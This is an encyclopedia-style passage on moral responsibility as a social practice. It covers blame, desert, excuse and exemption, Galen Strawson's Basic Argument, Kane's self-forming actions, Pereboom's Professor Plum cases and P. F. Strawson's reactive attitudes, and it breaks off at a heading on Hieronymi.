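# Moral responsibility as a social convention: the practice-based view of blame and desert

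## Responsibility, blame and desert

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and something they did that makes praise or blame a proper response to it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this relation requires, and for much of the subject's history they argued mainly about free will. Many held that people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, or only if they were in some deep sense the source of what they did. Another tradition begins with people's habits of resenting, excusing, apologising to and forgiving one another, and treats responsibility as part of those habits. Some of its defenders compare these habits to a convention, such as driving on one side of the road, that lets people who depend on each other get along.

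A small wrong can illustrate the terms responsibility, blame and desert. Ruth tells her friend Daniel, in confidence, that she is applying for jobs elsewhere. Daniel repeats it over lunch to someone who works with her. By the end of the week Ruth's manager knows, and gives a teammate a project that Ruth had counted on.

### Cause, answerability, blame and desert

Daniel's remark, the colleague's chat with the manager and the manager's decision all caused Ruth's loss. But causal responsibility implies very little about moral responsibility, since objects and infants can cause harm too. Caruso and Pereboom's *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* gives the examples of a fallen branch that damages a roof and an infant who is sick on a favourite shirt. Competent adults can also cause harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a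 person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody in that position had reason to expect.

Ruth can also ask Daniel why he did it. The question makes sense because he acted on his own judgement about what mattered. He may have thought the colleague could help, or enjoyed having news. Philosophers call being open to this demand for reasons answerability. Someone could hold Daniel answerable, and want an explanation, an apology and better conduct next time, without thinking that he should suffer for what he did. Accountability goes further, because an accountable person is open to blame, praise or sanction for what they have done. The two traditions disagree mainly about this kind of moral responsibility. Questions of fairness are more pressing for accountability than for answerability, because sanctions can hurt.

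Blame is something Ruth does or feels. She may tell Daniel off, stop confiding in him, or say nothing and resent him for months. Resentment is one of the "reactive attitudes", the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson's name for emotional responses to the good or ill will people show. Indignation, guilt and gratitude are others. Brink and Nelkin (2024) argue in *The Nature and Significance of Blame* that every case of blame has the same core, an aversive attitude towards a person based on a belief that the person is blameworthy. This attitude normally leads to protest, coldness and demands for an apology, but fear or prudence can prevent them, so people can blame the dead, or a powerful boss, in silence.

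Since the belief can be false, Ruth may blame Daniel for a leak that came from somebody else. Conversely, Daniel may be fully blameworthy while Ruth has good reason to leave him alone, perhaps because she gave away one of his secrets last year and would be a hypocrite to complain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes the standard structure of a claim that someone deserves something. It involves a deserver, a thing deserved, and a "desert base", the feature because of which the deserver deserves that thing. Here the deserver is Daniel, the thing deserved is Ruth's resentment, and the base is that he knowingly passed on what she told him in confidence.

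Brink and Nelkin distinguish being blameworthy from deserving blame, though in ordinary talk the two mean nearly the same thing. Desert, in the sense that matters for fairness, concerns things that set back or advance a person's interests, and blame does not always do either. If Daniel had grown tired of Ruth and was glad to lose her, her anger would not set back his interests, yet it would still fit what he did. On Brink and Nelkin's view, the conditions that make blame fitting also make the wrongdoer deserve some setback, whether or not blame supplies it. They add that deserving a setback does not by itself make it good that the setback comes. This seems right, and so someone can believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer without holding that anybody ought to make them suffer.

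### Excuse and exemption

Suppose Daniel typed Ruth's news into a message to his wife and accidentally sent it to someone else, or had good reason to believe that Ruth had already told the whole office. Accident and ignorance are excuses here because they show that his act did not express the disregard for Ruth that it seemed to. They do not change his general standing as someone from whom Ruth may expect discretion, and she can blame him if he leaks her next secret on purpose.

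Now suppose that the person who told was Ruth's four-year-old nephew, who had overheard her on the telephone. Ruth does not need to look for an excuse, such as an accident or a misunderstanding. The boy is exempt because nobody can yet reasonably demand that he keep a confidence. Gary Watson, an American philosopher who developed Strawson's ideas, gave the terms "excuse" and "exemption" their current use. In *Contracting Responsibility*, Lenman (2000) says that the character of an action may excuse and the character of an agent may exempt.

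A four-year-old who blurts out a secret from spite can still be exempt from blame. Brink and Nelkin point out that people often judge a small child to have acted with ill will without blaming the child. The child lacks some capacity that accountability requires, but philosophers disagree about which one. This disagreement makes psychopaths a hard case. Many fully understand what others expect of them, but if they cannot respond to moral reasons, it may be unfair to hold them to account.

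Exemption can also be temporary. An adult may be exempt during a psychotic episode and accountable again once it ends.

### Two ideas of desert

When Ruth thinks that Daniel deserves her anger, she may mean either of two things, and she usually has no reason to notice which.

She may mean that Daniel deserves blame simply because of what he did and what he knew when he did it, which is called basic desert. Derk Pereboom, who made the phrase prominent, writes in the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* that a wrongdoer who understands the moral status of an act deserves blame "just because she has performed the action". Desert is "basic" when it has no deeper justification, so Daniel's desert does not come from the good that blaming him would do or from an agreement that reasonable people would accept.

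Or she may mean that, by the rules that people like her and Daniel live under, a friend who betrays a confidence is due anger. On this practice-based view of desert, a person deserves a response because the rules of an existing practice assign it to what the person did. A social practice, in this sense, is a shared, rule-governed pattern of activity that gives the actions within it their meaning, as a game gives meaning to its moves. Outside morality, for example, a runner who crosses the line first deserves the medal because the rules of racing award it to whoever does so, and nobody thinks she would deserve a medal for running just as fast to catch a bus.

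Many philosophers would not call this desert. They reserve that word for what people merit whatever the rules may be, and use "entitlement" for what an institution's rules grant them. The encyclopedia's entry on desert gives the example of a grandfather who leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and kind one. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money under inheritance law but does not deserve it. In another example, an athlete trains for years and makes great sacrifices, but the organisers cancel the competition. No rule gives her a right to compete, yet it seems natural to say that she deserved the chance.

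These cases cast some doubt on practice-based desert because they suggest that people can deserve things even outside a given set of rules. A defender can answer that the judgments of desert in these cases come from a wider practice, the ordinary morality of effort and kindness, which has its own rules. Much of the dispute between the two traditions is about whether this answer works for blame.

Basic and practice-based desert both depend on what Daniel did. On either view, when Ruth resents him she is thinking about the lunch, not about how her resentment might improve him. The two ideas give different results for a society in which nobody has ever blamed anyone and no rules about blame exist. A person who betrayed someone there would still deserve blame in the basic sense, if basic desert exists, but could not deserve it in the practice-based sense.

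### Why determinism seems to matter

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world long before Daniel's birth, together with the laws, settled what he would say over lunch. In the best-known version of this argument, Peter van Inwagen observes that neither the remote past nor the laws are up to us, and concludes that their consequences, including our own acts, are not up to us either. It then seems unfair to make Daniel suffer for his remark, especially if the only purpose is to give him what he deserves.

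Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. They usually start by distinguishing being caused to do something from being forced to do it. Nobody forced Daniel to tell. He told because he wanted to, and he would have kept quiet if he had chosen to. A well-known objection is that people who act from brainwashing or an overwhelming compulsion may also be doing what they want. Later compatibilists therefore add a further condition, commonly that the person can recognise reasons and act on them.

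Incompatibilists think that people cannot be responsible for what they do if determinism is true. Some, called libertarians in this debate, conclude that determinism is false and that people act freely.

Sceptics think that nobody has the responsibility that basic desert requires. Some argue that such responsibility is impossible whether or not determinism is true, because it would require people to have made themselves. The sceptics Caruso and Pereboom still accept answerability and the parts of blaming that aim at mending relationships and at the wrongdoer's moral growth. They would also let victims claim compensation, arguing that victims have rights and that a weaker kind of responsibility is enough to support the claim.

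Compatibilism is the most common view about free will among philosophers. In a 2020 survey reported on PhilPeople's *Free will* page, 59 per cent of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards it, against 19 per cent for libertarianism and 11 per cent for the view that there is no free will. The survey did not cover desert, and a compatibilist may well think that Daniel acted freely and that his desert is practice-based.

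### Three ways in which responsibility could be a convention

A convention is, roughly, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though a different one would have worked. The claim that responsibility is a convention can mean at least three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The explanatory claim is that the practice of holding people responsible exists because it solves a social problem. Confiding in others is worthwhile only where most people keep secrets, and nobody can watch a friend all the time. If people reliably resent those who tell, friends have a reason not to. Quigley (2024), in *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, takes a general account of this sort from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. In many situations each person does best by cheating while the others cooperate, so self-interest alone will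 not hold a group together. On this account, groups whose members got angry at rule-breakers, and acted on that anger even when it left them worse off, cooperated better and outlasted groups that lacked the habit. This is a claim about history and psychology, so evidence could overturn it.

The constitutive claim is that being responsible consists in having a certain status within the practice. No footballer was offside before there was an offside rule, and on this view Daniel's accountability likewise depends on the practice. The practice counts him as someone from whom friends may demand discretion and counts what he did as a breach, and there is no further fact about his responsibility for it to get right or wrong. Holroyd, in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, calls this the "social thesis" and contrasts it with the idea that responsibility rests on something metaphysically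 deep that exists before any social relations.

Chad Van Schoelandt defends a similar claim in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*. He argues that resentment is fitting only where people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the demand at issue, and that shared social norms can supply this recognition. On this account, Ruth's resentment would not be fitting if she had mentioned her applications without asking for secrecy and Daniel had come from a town where people discuss such things freely.

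Brink and Nelkin reject the constitutive claim. They think a person is blameworthy because they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong and did not take it. Whether they had that opportunity depends on their competence and control over the situation, not on how anyone responds. Brink and Nelkin also doubt that a social function could define blame. If blaming children turned out to make them worse at internalizing moral rules, they argue, nobody would conclude that parents had never really blamed their children. This example doesn't count against the explanatory claim, since a practice can arise for one purpose and later fail to serve it.

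The justificatory claim, known as instrumentalism about responsibility, is that the effects of the practice justify it. Manuel Vargas is its best-known current defender. As Holroyd describes his view, praise and blame are justified because they develop and sustain people who notice moral considerations and act on them. This justification applies to the practice as a whole, so Ruth need not expect her anger to do Daniel any good, just as a referee need not expect a particular penalty to improve football.

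Many writers hold more than one of these claims. In *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility*, Vargas maintains that responsibility practices both "arise from and are justified by" the needs of creatures who live cooperatively. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, justifies the practices by their effects and also defines a responsible agent as one who can develop and maintain moral agency through being held responsible. In *What's the Point of Blame* (2016), Miranda Fricker takes the point of blame to be bringing the wrongdoer's moral understanding into line with the blamer's. She opens with the thought that philosophers can sometimes "explain and thereby vindicate" a practice, which implies that the explanation itself can justify it.

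Suppose people did come to resent those who betray secrets because members of groups that felt this resentment could trust one another. A believer in basic desert can accept this explanation and still say that Daniel deserves blame because he knew what he was doing, just as a snake is venomous whatever the origin of the human fear of snakes. A thoroughgoing sceptic can also accept the explanatory claim while rejecting the constitutive and justificatory ones. This sceptic holds that real accountability would require a kind of control over oneself that no social status can confer, and that it is wrong to make Daniel suffer for everyone else's benefit.

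A practice can solve a problem without being good. Members of a criminal gang also need to keep secrets, and they also turn on anyone who talks. The same explanation fits them, perhaps better than it fits Ruth's friends, but it gives nobody a reason to approve of what they do to informers. Holroyd makes the related point that if human psychology made resentment unavoidable, that would explain the practice without justifying it.

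The constitutive claim can also hold without the justificatory one. Quigley borrows a comparison with humour from the philosopher David Shoemaker. If everyone in a group finds a joke funny, a disapproving "that's not funny" is a sort of mistake, but "that shouldn't be funny" makes sense. In the same way, Quigley thinks, a person who is responsible by the standards of the practice really is responsible, but a critic can still say that the practice should change so that he would not be. Quigley thinks cooperative society needs some backward-looking blame, and that only the minimum it needs is justified.

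## Ultimate responsibility

The sceptic who doubts that any social status could make Daniel accountable thinks accountability requires ultimate responsibility. Daniel would have to be the final source of his remark, which includes being responsible for whatever in his character or motives produced it. Philosophers who accept this requirement disagree about whether anyone meets it. Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, argues that nobody could, while Robert Kane, a libertarian, argues that people sometimes do. Derk Pereboom uses four stories about a murderer called Professor Plum to argue for the requirement itself.

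Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses the story of heaven and hell to explain the responsibility he means. People have it if it at least makes sense to suppose that some of them could justly suffer forever in hell while others enjoy bliss in heaven. Understanding the story doesn't require believing it, and plenty of atheists have believed in this sort of responsibility. But eternal torment is a distracting example, because a person can think that wrongdoers deserve something without thinking that anyone deserves that. Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, ask instead whether an all-knowing judge could ever be right to treat people a little better or worse after death because of what they did in life. Nothing the judge does can deter anyone or repair anything, so only basic desert could justify the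 difference.

Suppose Daniel, Ruth and everyone who knew them are long dead. If it would still be fair for the judge to give Daniel one slightly worse afternoon than a friend who kept the secret, Daniel deserves it in the basic sense.

### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson's case against this kind of responsibility, which he calls the Basic Argument, comes in several versions. Applied to Daniel, it goes like this:

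1. Daniel did what he did because of how he is, mentally speaking: what he wants, what he values, how he weighs one thing against another.
2. So he is ultimately responsible for telling only if he is ultimately responsible for how he is, at least in the mental respects that led him to tell.
3. He is ultimately responsible for being that way only if he consciously chose to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
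4. He could make such a choice only in the light of preferences and values that he already had.
5. So he must be ultimately responsible for those preferences and values too, which requires a still earlier choice in the light of still earlier preferences, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. So Daniel is not ultimately responsible for telling, and nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

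The argument does not depend on determinism. Chance may have helped form Daniel's character or influenced his decision at lunch, but he did not control that either, and Galen Strawson thinks it absurd that something random could help make him responsible. The argument also allows that people can change. Daniel might resolve next month to be more discreet, and succeed. But what moved him to try, and how well he succeeded, would depend on the temperament and experience he already had, which ultimately came from heredity and early childhood.

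In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman calls it uncontentious that people act because of how they are, since nearly everyone agrees that people are responsible only for actions they perform for reasons. But whether the claim is uncontentious depends on what "because" means. In one version of the argument, Galen Strawson writes that what you intentionally do "flows necessarily from how you are", and a libertarian will reject "necessarily". Almost everybody can accept the weaker claim that character helps to explain action, but then an opponent may argue that responsibility lies in what character does not determine.

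Some libertarians locate ultimate responsibility in a self that stands apart from its character and uses its own power to choose among the desires that character supplies. Galen Strawson answers that this self, too, decides as it does because of the way it is, or else by chance, so the question of ultimate responsibility arises again for the self. Other libertarians hold that a person can cause a choice directly, without earlier events settling it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), sceptics often admit that such a power could in theory give people enough control to be morally responsible, but object that it does not fit our best physical theories.

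Nobody chooses beliefs and desires as deliberately as step 3 requires, and people often hold one another responsible for traits they merely left unchanged. Daniel, for example, may have known for years that he talks too much and done nothing about it. But relaxing step 3 doesn't stop the regress, because his inaction also came from how he was.

An endless past would not make ultimate responsibility possible either. Hartman points out that on Galen Strawson's conditions, even a being with infinitely many past choices would need some first act that introduced responsibility into the series. To perform that act, the being would already have to be responsible for its own nature, which is what the act was supposed to achieve. The requirement is therefore logically impossible to meet. Galen Strawson agrees, and denies that even God could meet it.

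The argument therefore depends on step 2, the claim that responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the character behind it. Galen Strawson agrees that this is the step to resist. He defends it by saying that people already half believe it. He cites Kant and Sartre, who were sure that we are responsible for our acts and concluded that we must somehow have made our own characters. He also suggests that most people have a vague sense of being responsible for how they are.

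Hartman doubts that common sense supports Galen Strawson's argument. Suppose that two judges would both freely take a bribe, but only one is offered a bribe because of how cases happened to be assigned. Most people blame the judge who took the money more than the one who would have taken it. They also praise someone who stops to help a beggar, even if that person stops because of a good upbringing and would have walked past after a worse one. These reactions conflict with step 2, though others support it, such as the feeling that blame should never depend on luck. Hartman argues that if common sense both supports and conflicts with the step, it can't be the reason for accepting it.

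He also suggests that its appeal comes from generalising too far from cases like one described by the philosopher Susan Wolf. A dictator's favourite son, JoJo, grows up at his father's side and comes to send people to torture chambers on a whim. Many people hesitate to blame him fully, because his upbringing seems to have damaged his ability to see what is wrong with what he does. They may conclude from such cases that every unchosen feature of a person undermines responsibility. But some unchosen features, such as the capacity to understand moral reasons, are what make a person responsible at all, and nobody could have freely chosen them without already having them. On Hartman's account, responsibility comes by degrees. A child who first acquires the relevant capacities is slightly responsible for what she does. Her acts gradually shape her character, and she becomes more responsible as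 the character becomes more her own.

This explains how someone could be responsible without having created herself, but it does little to persuade anyone who already finds step 2 plausible. The child's first slightly responsible act still came from a nature she had no part in making, and Galen Strawson would ask how she could deserve even slight harm for it. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, seems right to conclude that the ultimacy requirement may be true but cannot be an argument for the conviction that separates incompatibilists from compatibilists, because it expresses that conviction.

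The conviction that we are responsible is also strong. Galen Strawson imagines someone who is about to spend their last ten-pound note on a cake when they find a collector for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. It seems completely clear to them that the choice is up to them, whatever they believe about determinism. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, Strawson says that the impossibility of ultimate responsibility can be proved with complete certainty, but that he can't really accept it himself.

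### Kane's self-forming choices

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, keeps the requirement of ultimate responsibility and looks for a place where the regress can stop. He defines the requirement a little more narrowly than Galen Strawson does. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. If Daniel's character guaranteed that he would tell, he is ultimately responsible for telling only if he is at least partly responsible for that character, through things he did earlier. But if one of those earlier choices had no sufficient cause, he need not be responsible for anything before it.

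Kane calls such choices self-forming actions. He thinks they occur when someone wants two incompatible things and has to struggle between them. Most acts need not involve such a struggle. Daniel's remark may have been inevitable by the day of the lunch. He is still ultimately responsible for it if, years before, he was torn between loyalty and the pleasure of having news, and made some of the choices that turned him into someone who would say it.

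Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and get help out of conscience, but she also wants to go on out of ambition. Kane supposes that each motive has its own network in her brain and that each network interferes with the other. The interference is undetermined, so it is also undetermined which network will first reach the threshold that amounts to a choice. He compares her effort to solving a mathematical problem in a noisy room. The noise might have made you fail, but if you solve the problem, the solution is still your achievement. The businesswoman is in effect working on two problems at once, and whichever choice she makes, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses.

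Galen Strawson, replying to an earlier statement of Kane's view, asks of such a person "why am I not merely lucky?" Her past, motives and efforts were the same up to the moment of choice, and either choice could have followed. So chance seems to have made her a woman who helps rather than one who hurries on. Hard incompatibilists, who hold that neither determinism nor indeterminism leaves room for basic desert, make a similar point when they say that the agent disappears. On their view, she has nothing left to do at the decisive moment that would settle which choice occurs.

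Kane answers with cases in which chance plainly does not excuse. An angry husband swings his arm at his wife's glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves might have weakened the blow. If the table breaks, he can hardly blame chance. In another case, three assassins each kill a prime minister, though their unsteady arms gave them a 50, 80 and 100 per cent chance of success. Kane thinks it absurd to sentence them to 50, 80 and 100 years in prison. He adds that people never control their individual neurons when they act. They need only control the larger process, which can reach its goal even if some neurons malfunction.

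These cases show that a person can be fully responsible for an undetermined result, but they fit the businesswoman less well. Each assassin had already made up his mind, and chance affected only whether he hit the target. In the alley, chance affects which of two things the woman decides to do. Kane recognises this difference and offers the assassin only as a clue. He does show that she acts on purpose either way, so her choice is no accident. He doesn't show why she should deserve blame after one outcome and praise after the other, when everything about her before the choice was the same.

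Another problem, Galen Strawson observes, is that if accountability depends on undetermined events in the brain, nobody can know whether any human being is accountable, because no observation could show determinism to be false. Ruth's resentment would then rest on a guess about physics. Libertarians are still working on the luck objection, and in a doctoral dissertation Fiorello (2025) tries to undercut it by building on the idea of self-forming actions.

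### Professor Plum

Pereboom's argument is meant to persuade people who do not yet accept that responsibility must extend to the origins of character. His four cases differ only in the history of Plum's decision. In each, Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. Nobody forces him, and his desire is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on. He would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways, and he often governs his behaviour by moral reasons.

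- Case 1: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by a technology like radio. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that this guarantees a decision to kill White, which he would not otherwise have made.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he would one day reason his way to killing White.
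- Case 3: Plum's family and community trained him rigorously into the same habits of reasoning, when he was too young to prevent it.
- Case 4: Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature guarantee that he reasons in the same way.

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible, in the basic desert sense, in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between any case and the next could explain why Plum would be responsible in one but not the other. In every case, factors beyond Plum's control causally guarantee his decision. If that is why he is not responsible when the scientists press the button, he is not responsible under ordinary determinism either.

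Compatibilists can look for a relevant difference somewhere along the series, which McKenna calls a soft-line reply, and many have looked in Case 1. In Pereboom's original version, the scientists produced Plum's every state from moment to moment, and critics objected that Plum hardly acts at all. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore defends a version in which the scientists intervene once, by pushing a button. He compares the effect to that of disappointing news or a disgusting smell, which can make people behave worse without stopping them from being agents. In his example, deciding to kill White takes exactly fifteen units of egoism, so the scientists induce fifteen. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have taken sixteen, and he would have let White live. So the intervention is not irresistible, although it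 is enough in the actual circumstances.

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) still thinks that Plum does not act intentionally in Case 1. He compares the case to an example in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and then produces the matching bodily movements himself. The man's body moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decided whether it would. Buckareff thinks a second agent's intention interferes in the same way when the scientists press the button. The comparison seems strained for Pereboom's revised case, where the scientists act before Plum deliberates and leave him to do the deliberating. Even if the comparison succeeds, it rules out only Case 1, so Pereboom could begin with Case 2.

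Other soft-line replies depend on the fact that manipulators have purposes. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) group together the views on which being subject to another agent's will affects a person's freedom and responsibility. Many people would feel worse about being someone's tool than about being a product of circumstance. In reply, Pereboom replaces the scientists with a machine that came into being spontaneously, without a designer. He thinks that if the machine did the same thing to Plum, Plum would be no more responsible than before.

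McKenna advises compatibilists not to rely on soft-line replies, because an opponent can usually revise the story to remove the difference. He prefers the hard-line reply, which accepts that the four cases are alike and questions the verdict on Case 1. He starts from Case 4, where Plum is as complicated as anyone we know. Plum had a normal moral development, feels remorse and resentment, and understands what these feelings mean to other people. The dispute is about whether such a person is responsible if determinism is true, so nobody may assume at the outset that he isn't. McKenna concludes only that, if the neighbouring cases really are alike, it must also remain an open question whether Plum is responsible in Case 1.

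Many people find it incredible that someone in Plum's position in Case 1 could deserve blame, and that counts against the hard-line reply. But Pereboom himself says that a compatibilist who does not share his reactions can reject his argument without being irrational. Still, anyone who denies that blame requires ultimate responsibility must either say where in the series Plum becomes responsible, and why, or accept that a man may be to blame for a decision that scientists guaranteed by pressing a button.

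### Why the practice-based view does without it

Defenders of the practice-based view can agree that nobody chose their own starting character, that chance would not help, and that determinism may be true. But they deny step 2 of the Basic Argument, that accountability requires ultimate responsibility. Other compatibilists also deny it, but they say that some other fact about Daniel, such as his ability to recognise and act on reasons, is enough for accountability whatever anybody's customs are. On the practice-based view, this ability matters because the practice gives it a role. P. F. Strawson thought that a general theory such as determinism was the wrong kind of thing to overturn the practice.

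People commonly excuse someone whose brain others have tampered with, but they don't excuse everyone who was shaped by an ordinary upbringing. A defender of the practice-based view can therefore reply that Plum's standing may change somewhere between the button case and the ordinary upbringing, even if only the rules of the practice mark the place. Pereboom would ask what justifies a rule that draws the line there, and quoting the rule does not answer that question.

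Sceptics reply that no custom can make a person deserve harm. Galen Strawson concedes that institutions of blame and punishment may be indispensable, and that it may be a good thing that people cannot stop believing in ultimate responsibility. But he thinks that punishing people for their actions is no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour. In a village that had always shunned people with red hair, everyone would expect a red-haired man to be shunned, and the village's rules would call for it. He still would not deserve it, however old the custom was.

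A defender can point out that Ruth's resentment responds to the disregard Daniel's remark expressed, whereas the red-haired man is shunned for his hair, which expresses no attitude towards anyone. That difference is real, but the sceptic will say that Daniel no more created his capacity for disregard than the red-haired man created his hair. They still disagree about whether it can be fair to hurt someone for a bad will that they did not ultimately give themselves. Caruso and Morris stress the hurt and, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, treat open blame as close to punishment, since it is aimed at a person and often causes pain.

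Once everyone who took part in the practice is dead, its rules give nobody, including the imaginary judge, a reason to treat Daniel worse than the friend who kept quiet. A defender of the practice-based view should probably accept this and say that Daniel deserved Ruth's anger while they shared a life in which secrets mattered. Sceptics regard this reply as changing the subject.

| | Ultimate responsibility | Practice-based view |
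|---|---|---|
| What makes a blaming judgement true | The person knowingly did wrong and was the final source of the act. | The person broke a rule of the practice, and the practice recognises no excuse or exemption in the case. |
| What determinism would change | It would rule out accountability for everyone. On Galen Strawson's argument, accountability is impossible even without it. | Nothing, unless the practice itself treated determinism as an excuse. |
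| What counts as a mistake | Blaming anyone who was not the final source, even if the whole society agrees. | Misapplying the rules, for instance by blaming someone for an accident. Critics can also object to the rules themselves. |
| Whether the answer could differ between societies | No. Only beliefs about it could differ. | Yes, where the rules differ. |

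## Responsibility as a social practice

Most modern versions of the practice-based view go back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture given at the British Academy in May 1962. Strawson tried to reconcile two camps, which he called optimists and pessimists. Optimists, a label that fits Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, justified blame and punishment by their good effects on behaviour, which do not depend on whether determinism is true. Pessimists thought that determinism would make blame and punishment unjust. Strawson spent only a few lines on a third group, the moral sceptics, who think that responsibility is a confused idea even if determinism is false. His son Galen later defended that position.

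An optimist would tell Ruth that she may blame Daniel because blame will make him more careful, and that he acted freely because nobody compelled him, he was sane, and he knew what he was doing. A pessimist can accept all this and still ask why that sort of freedom makes it just to blame him. The optimist can only answer that blame changes how people with that freedom behave. Strawson agrees with the pessimist that these good effects are "not even the right sort of basis" for blame, because people who blame are responding to what someone did, while the optimist describes them as managing him. But Strawson finds the missing element in the ordinary feelings people have towards those who treat them well or badly, and thinks the pessimist is wrong to look for it in a special freedom that determinism would rule out.

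### The participant and objective stances

People care a lot about the attitudes that others' actions reveal. In Strawson's example, someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you just as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you won't resent the accident. This resentment reflects a demand that others show you reasonable goodwill. People make the same demand on behalf of others, and on themselves, so Ruth's sister may be indignant with Daniel, and Daniel may feel guilty. Strawson thinks that these attitudes are connected, and calls someone who resents wrongs to himself but never minds wrongs to others a "moral solipsist".

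He also holds that making the demand is the same thing as being prone to the attitudes. Ruth demands discretion from Daniel in so far as she is ready to resent him if he talks, even if she has never said or thought that he ought to be discreet.

Someone who is open to these feelings towards another person takes what Strawson calls the participant attitude. In *Freedom and Resentment*, he contrasts it with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, cure, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. You can fight someone you see this way, but you can only pretend to quarrel with him. People mostly take this attitude towards those who are severely deluded or very young. They can also take it towards ordinary adults for a while, to relieve the strain of a relationship, to help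 them make policy, or out of curiosity. If Ruth gets tired of being angry, she may start to think of Daniel as she would of a thin office wall, something to remember before she speaks. Strawson doubts that anyone can keep this up for long.

The two attitudes explain why excuses differ from exemptions. Ruth can accept an excuse from Daniel and go on dealing with him as a participant, but if she exempts him, she wholly or partly gives up the participant attitude. Adults mix the two attitudes toward small children, and the mixture changes as the children grow up.

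People who excuse someone by saying "he didn't know" or "he's only a child" do not mean that prior causes fixed what he did. If determinism is true, prior causes fix what everyone does, including people who have no excuse. Strawson thinks it would be grotesque to describe growing up as a gradual escape from determinism. Similarly, a psychoanalyst restores a patient's freedom by helping the patient act more on conscious purposes and less on unconscious ones, not by making the patient's behaviour undetermined.

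This account also includes desert. Indignation involves withdrawing some goodwill from the wrongdoer, and with it some of the usual wish to spare him suffering. An offender who shares the attitude may accept a punishment as his due. Strawson thinks these responses, together with the other reactive attitudes, supply everything people mean by desert. An optimist who adds the attitudes to his account therefore has what the pessimist wanted, without what Strawson calls the "panicky metaphysics" of libertarianism.

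The pessimist may reply that the attitudes themselves need a justification. Strawson answers that people can justify or criticise particular reactions and can reform the standards behind them. But he holds that the general framework of attitudes comes with human society and "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside. He compares the framework to induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. People can learn to reason better from experience, but they never chose to reason from experience and could not stop.

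### Three arguments against giving the attitudes up

Strawson gives at least three arguments that a belief in determinism should not make people abandon the reactive attitudes. He moves quickly between them, and they are not equally good.

One of Strawson's arguments against giving up the reactive attitudes is that people could not do it. If everyone always took the objective attitude, nobody would have friendships or quarrels as we know them, and *Freedom and Resentment* calls this change "practically inconceivable". Strawson relied on the same thought in his later lectures, *Skepticism and Naturalism*, which describe the human disposition to these attitudes as "naturally secured" against arguments that they are unjustified. McKenna and Russell use that passage as the epigraph to their introduction to essays on his work.

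Being unable to give up an attitude does not justify it, and a man who cannot stop fearing spiders has not shown that they are dangerous. Strawson's comparison with induction is meant to answer this objection, since nobody can justify induction from outside, yet nobody thinks of it as a phobia. But someone who gave up induction would have no other way of forming expectations, while someone who gives up desert can still respond to wrongdoers in other ways. The sceptics Caruso and Pereboom would keep demands for explanation, apology and reconciliation, and they do not suggest treating everyone as a patient. Strawson is probably right that nobody could live by the objective attitude alone, but he gives much less reason to think that nobody could stop believing that wrongdoers deserve to be hurt.

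Strawson next supposes that people could choose whether to keep blaming one another. He argues that they could choose rationally only by weighing what human life would gain and lose, and that the truth of determinism would have no bearing on this. But the pessimist had asked whether blame is fair. A family might be happier for always blaming the same child, but this would not make the blame fair. Strawson also seems to offer the kind of reason he rejected from the optimist. And if it is unfair to blame people for what they were determined to do, that unfairness is one of the losses to be weighed, so determinism might matter to the choice.

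The remaining argument uses standards that the pessimist already accepts. Determinism would undermine blame if it gave everyone an excuse or an exemption. It does not give everyone an excuse, since it does not imply that whoever causes harm does so through ignorance, accident or necessity. If everyone who caused harm did so in one of these ways, Strawson says, it would be due to "the reign of universal goodwill". Determinism does not exempt everyone either, because people exempt those whose abnormality shuts them out of ordinary adult relationships, and it would be self-contradictory to say that everyone is abnormal.

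The last step seems too quick. Paul Russell, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that determinism could not make everyone abnormal but thinks it might show that normal people lack some moral capacity that matters to responsibility. People presumably exempt the deluded from blame because the deluded lack certain abilities, not because they are rare. If a drug in the water supply made the whole population deluded, delusion would become normal, but it would be strange to start blaming people for what they did under the drug's influence.

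### Hieronymi's reconstruction

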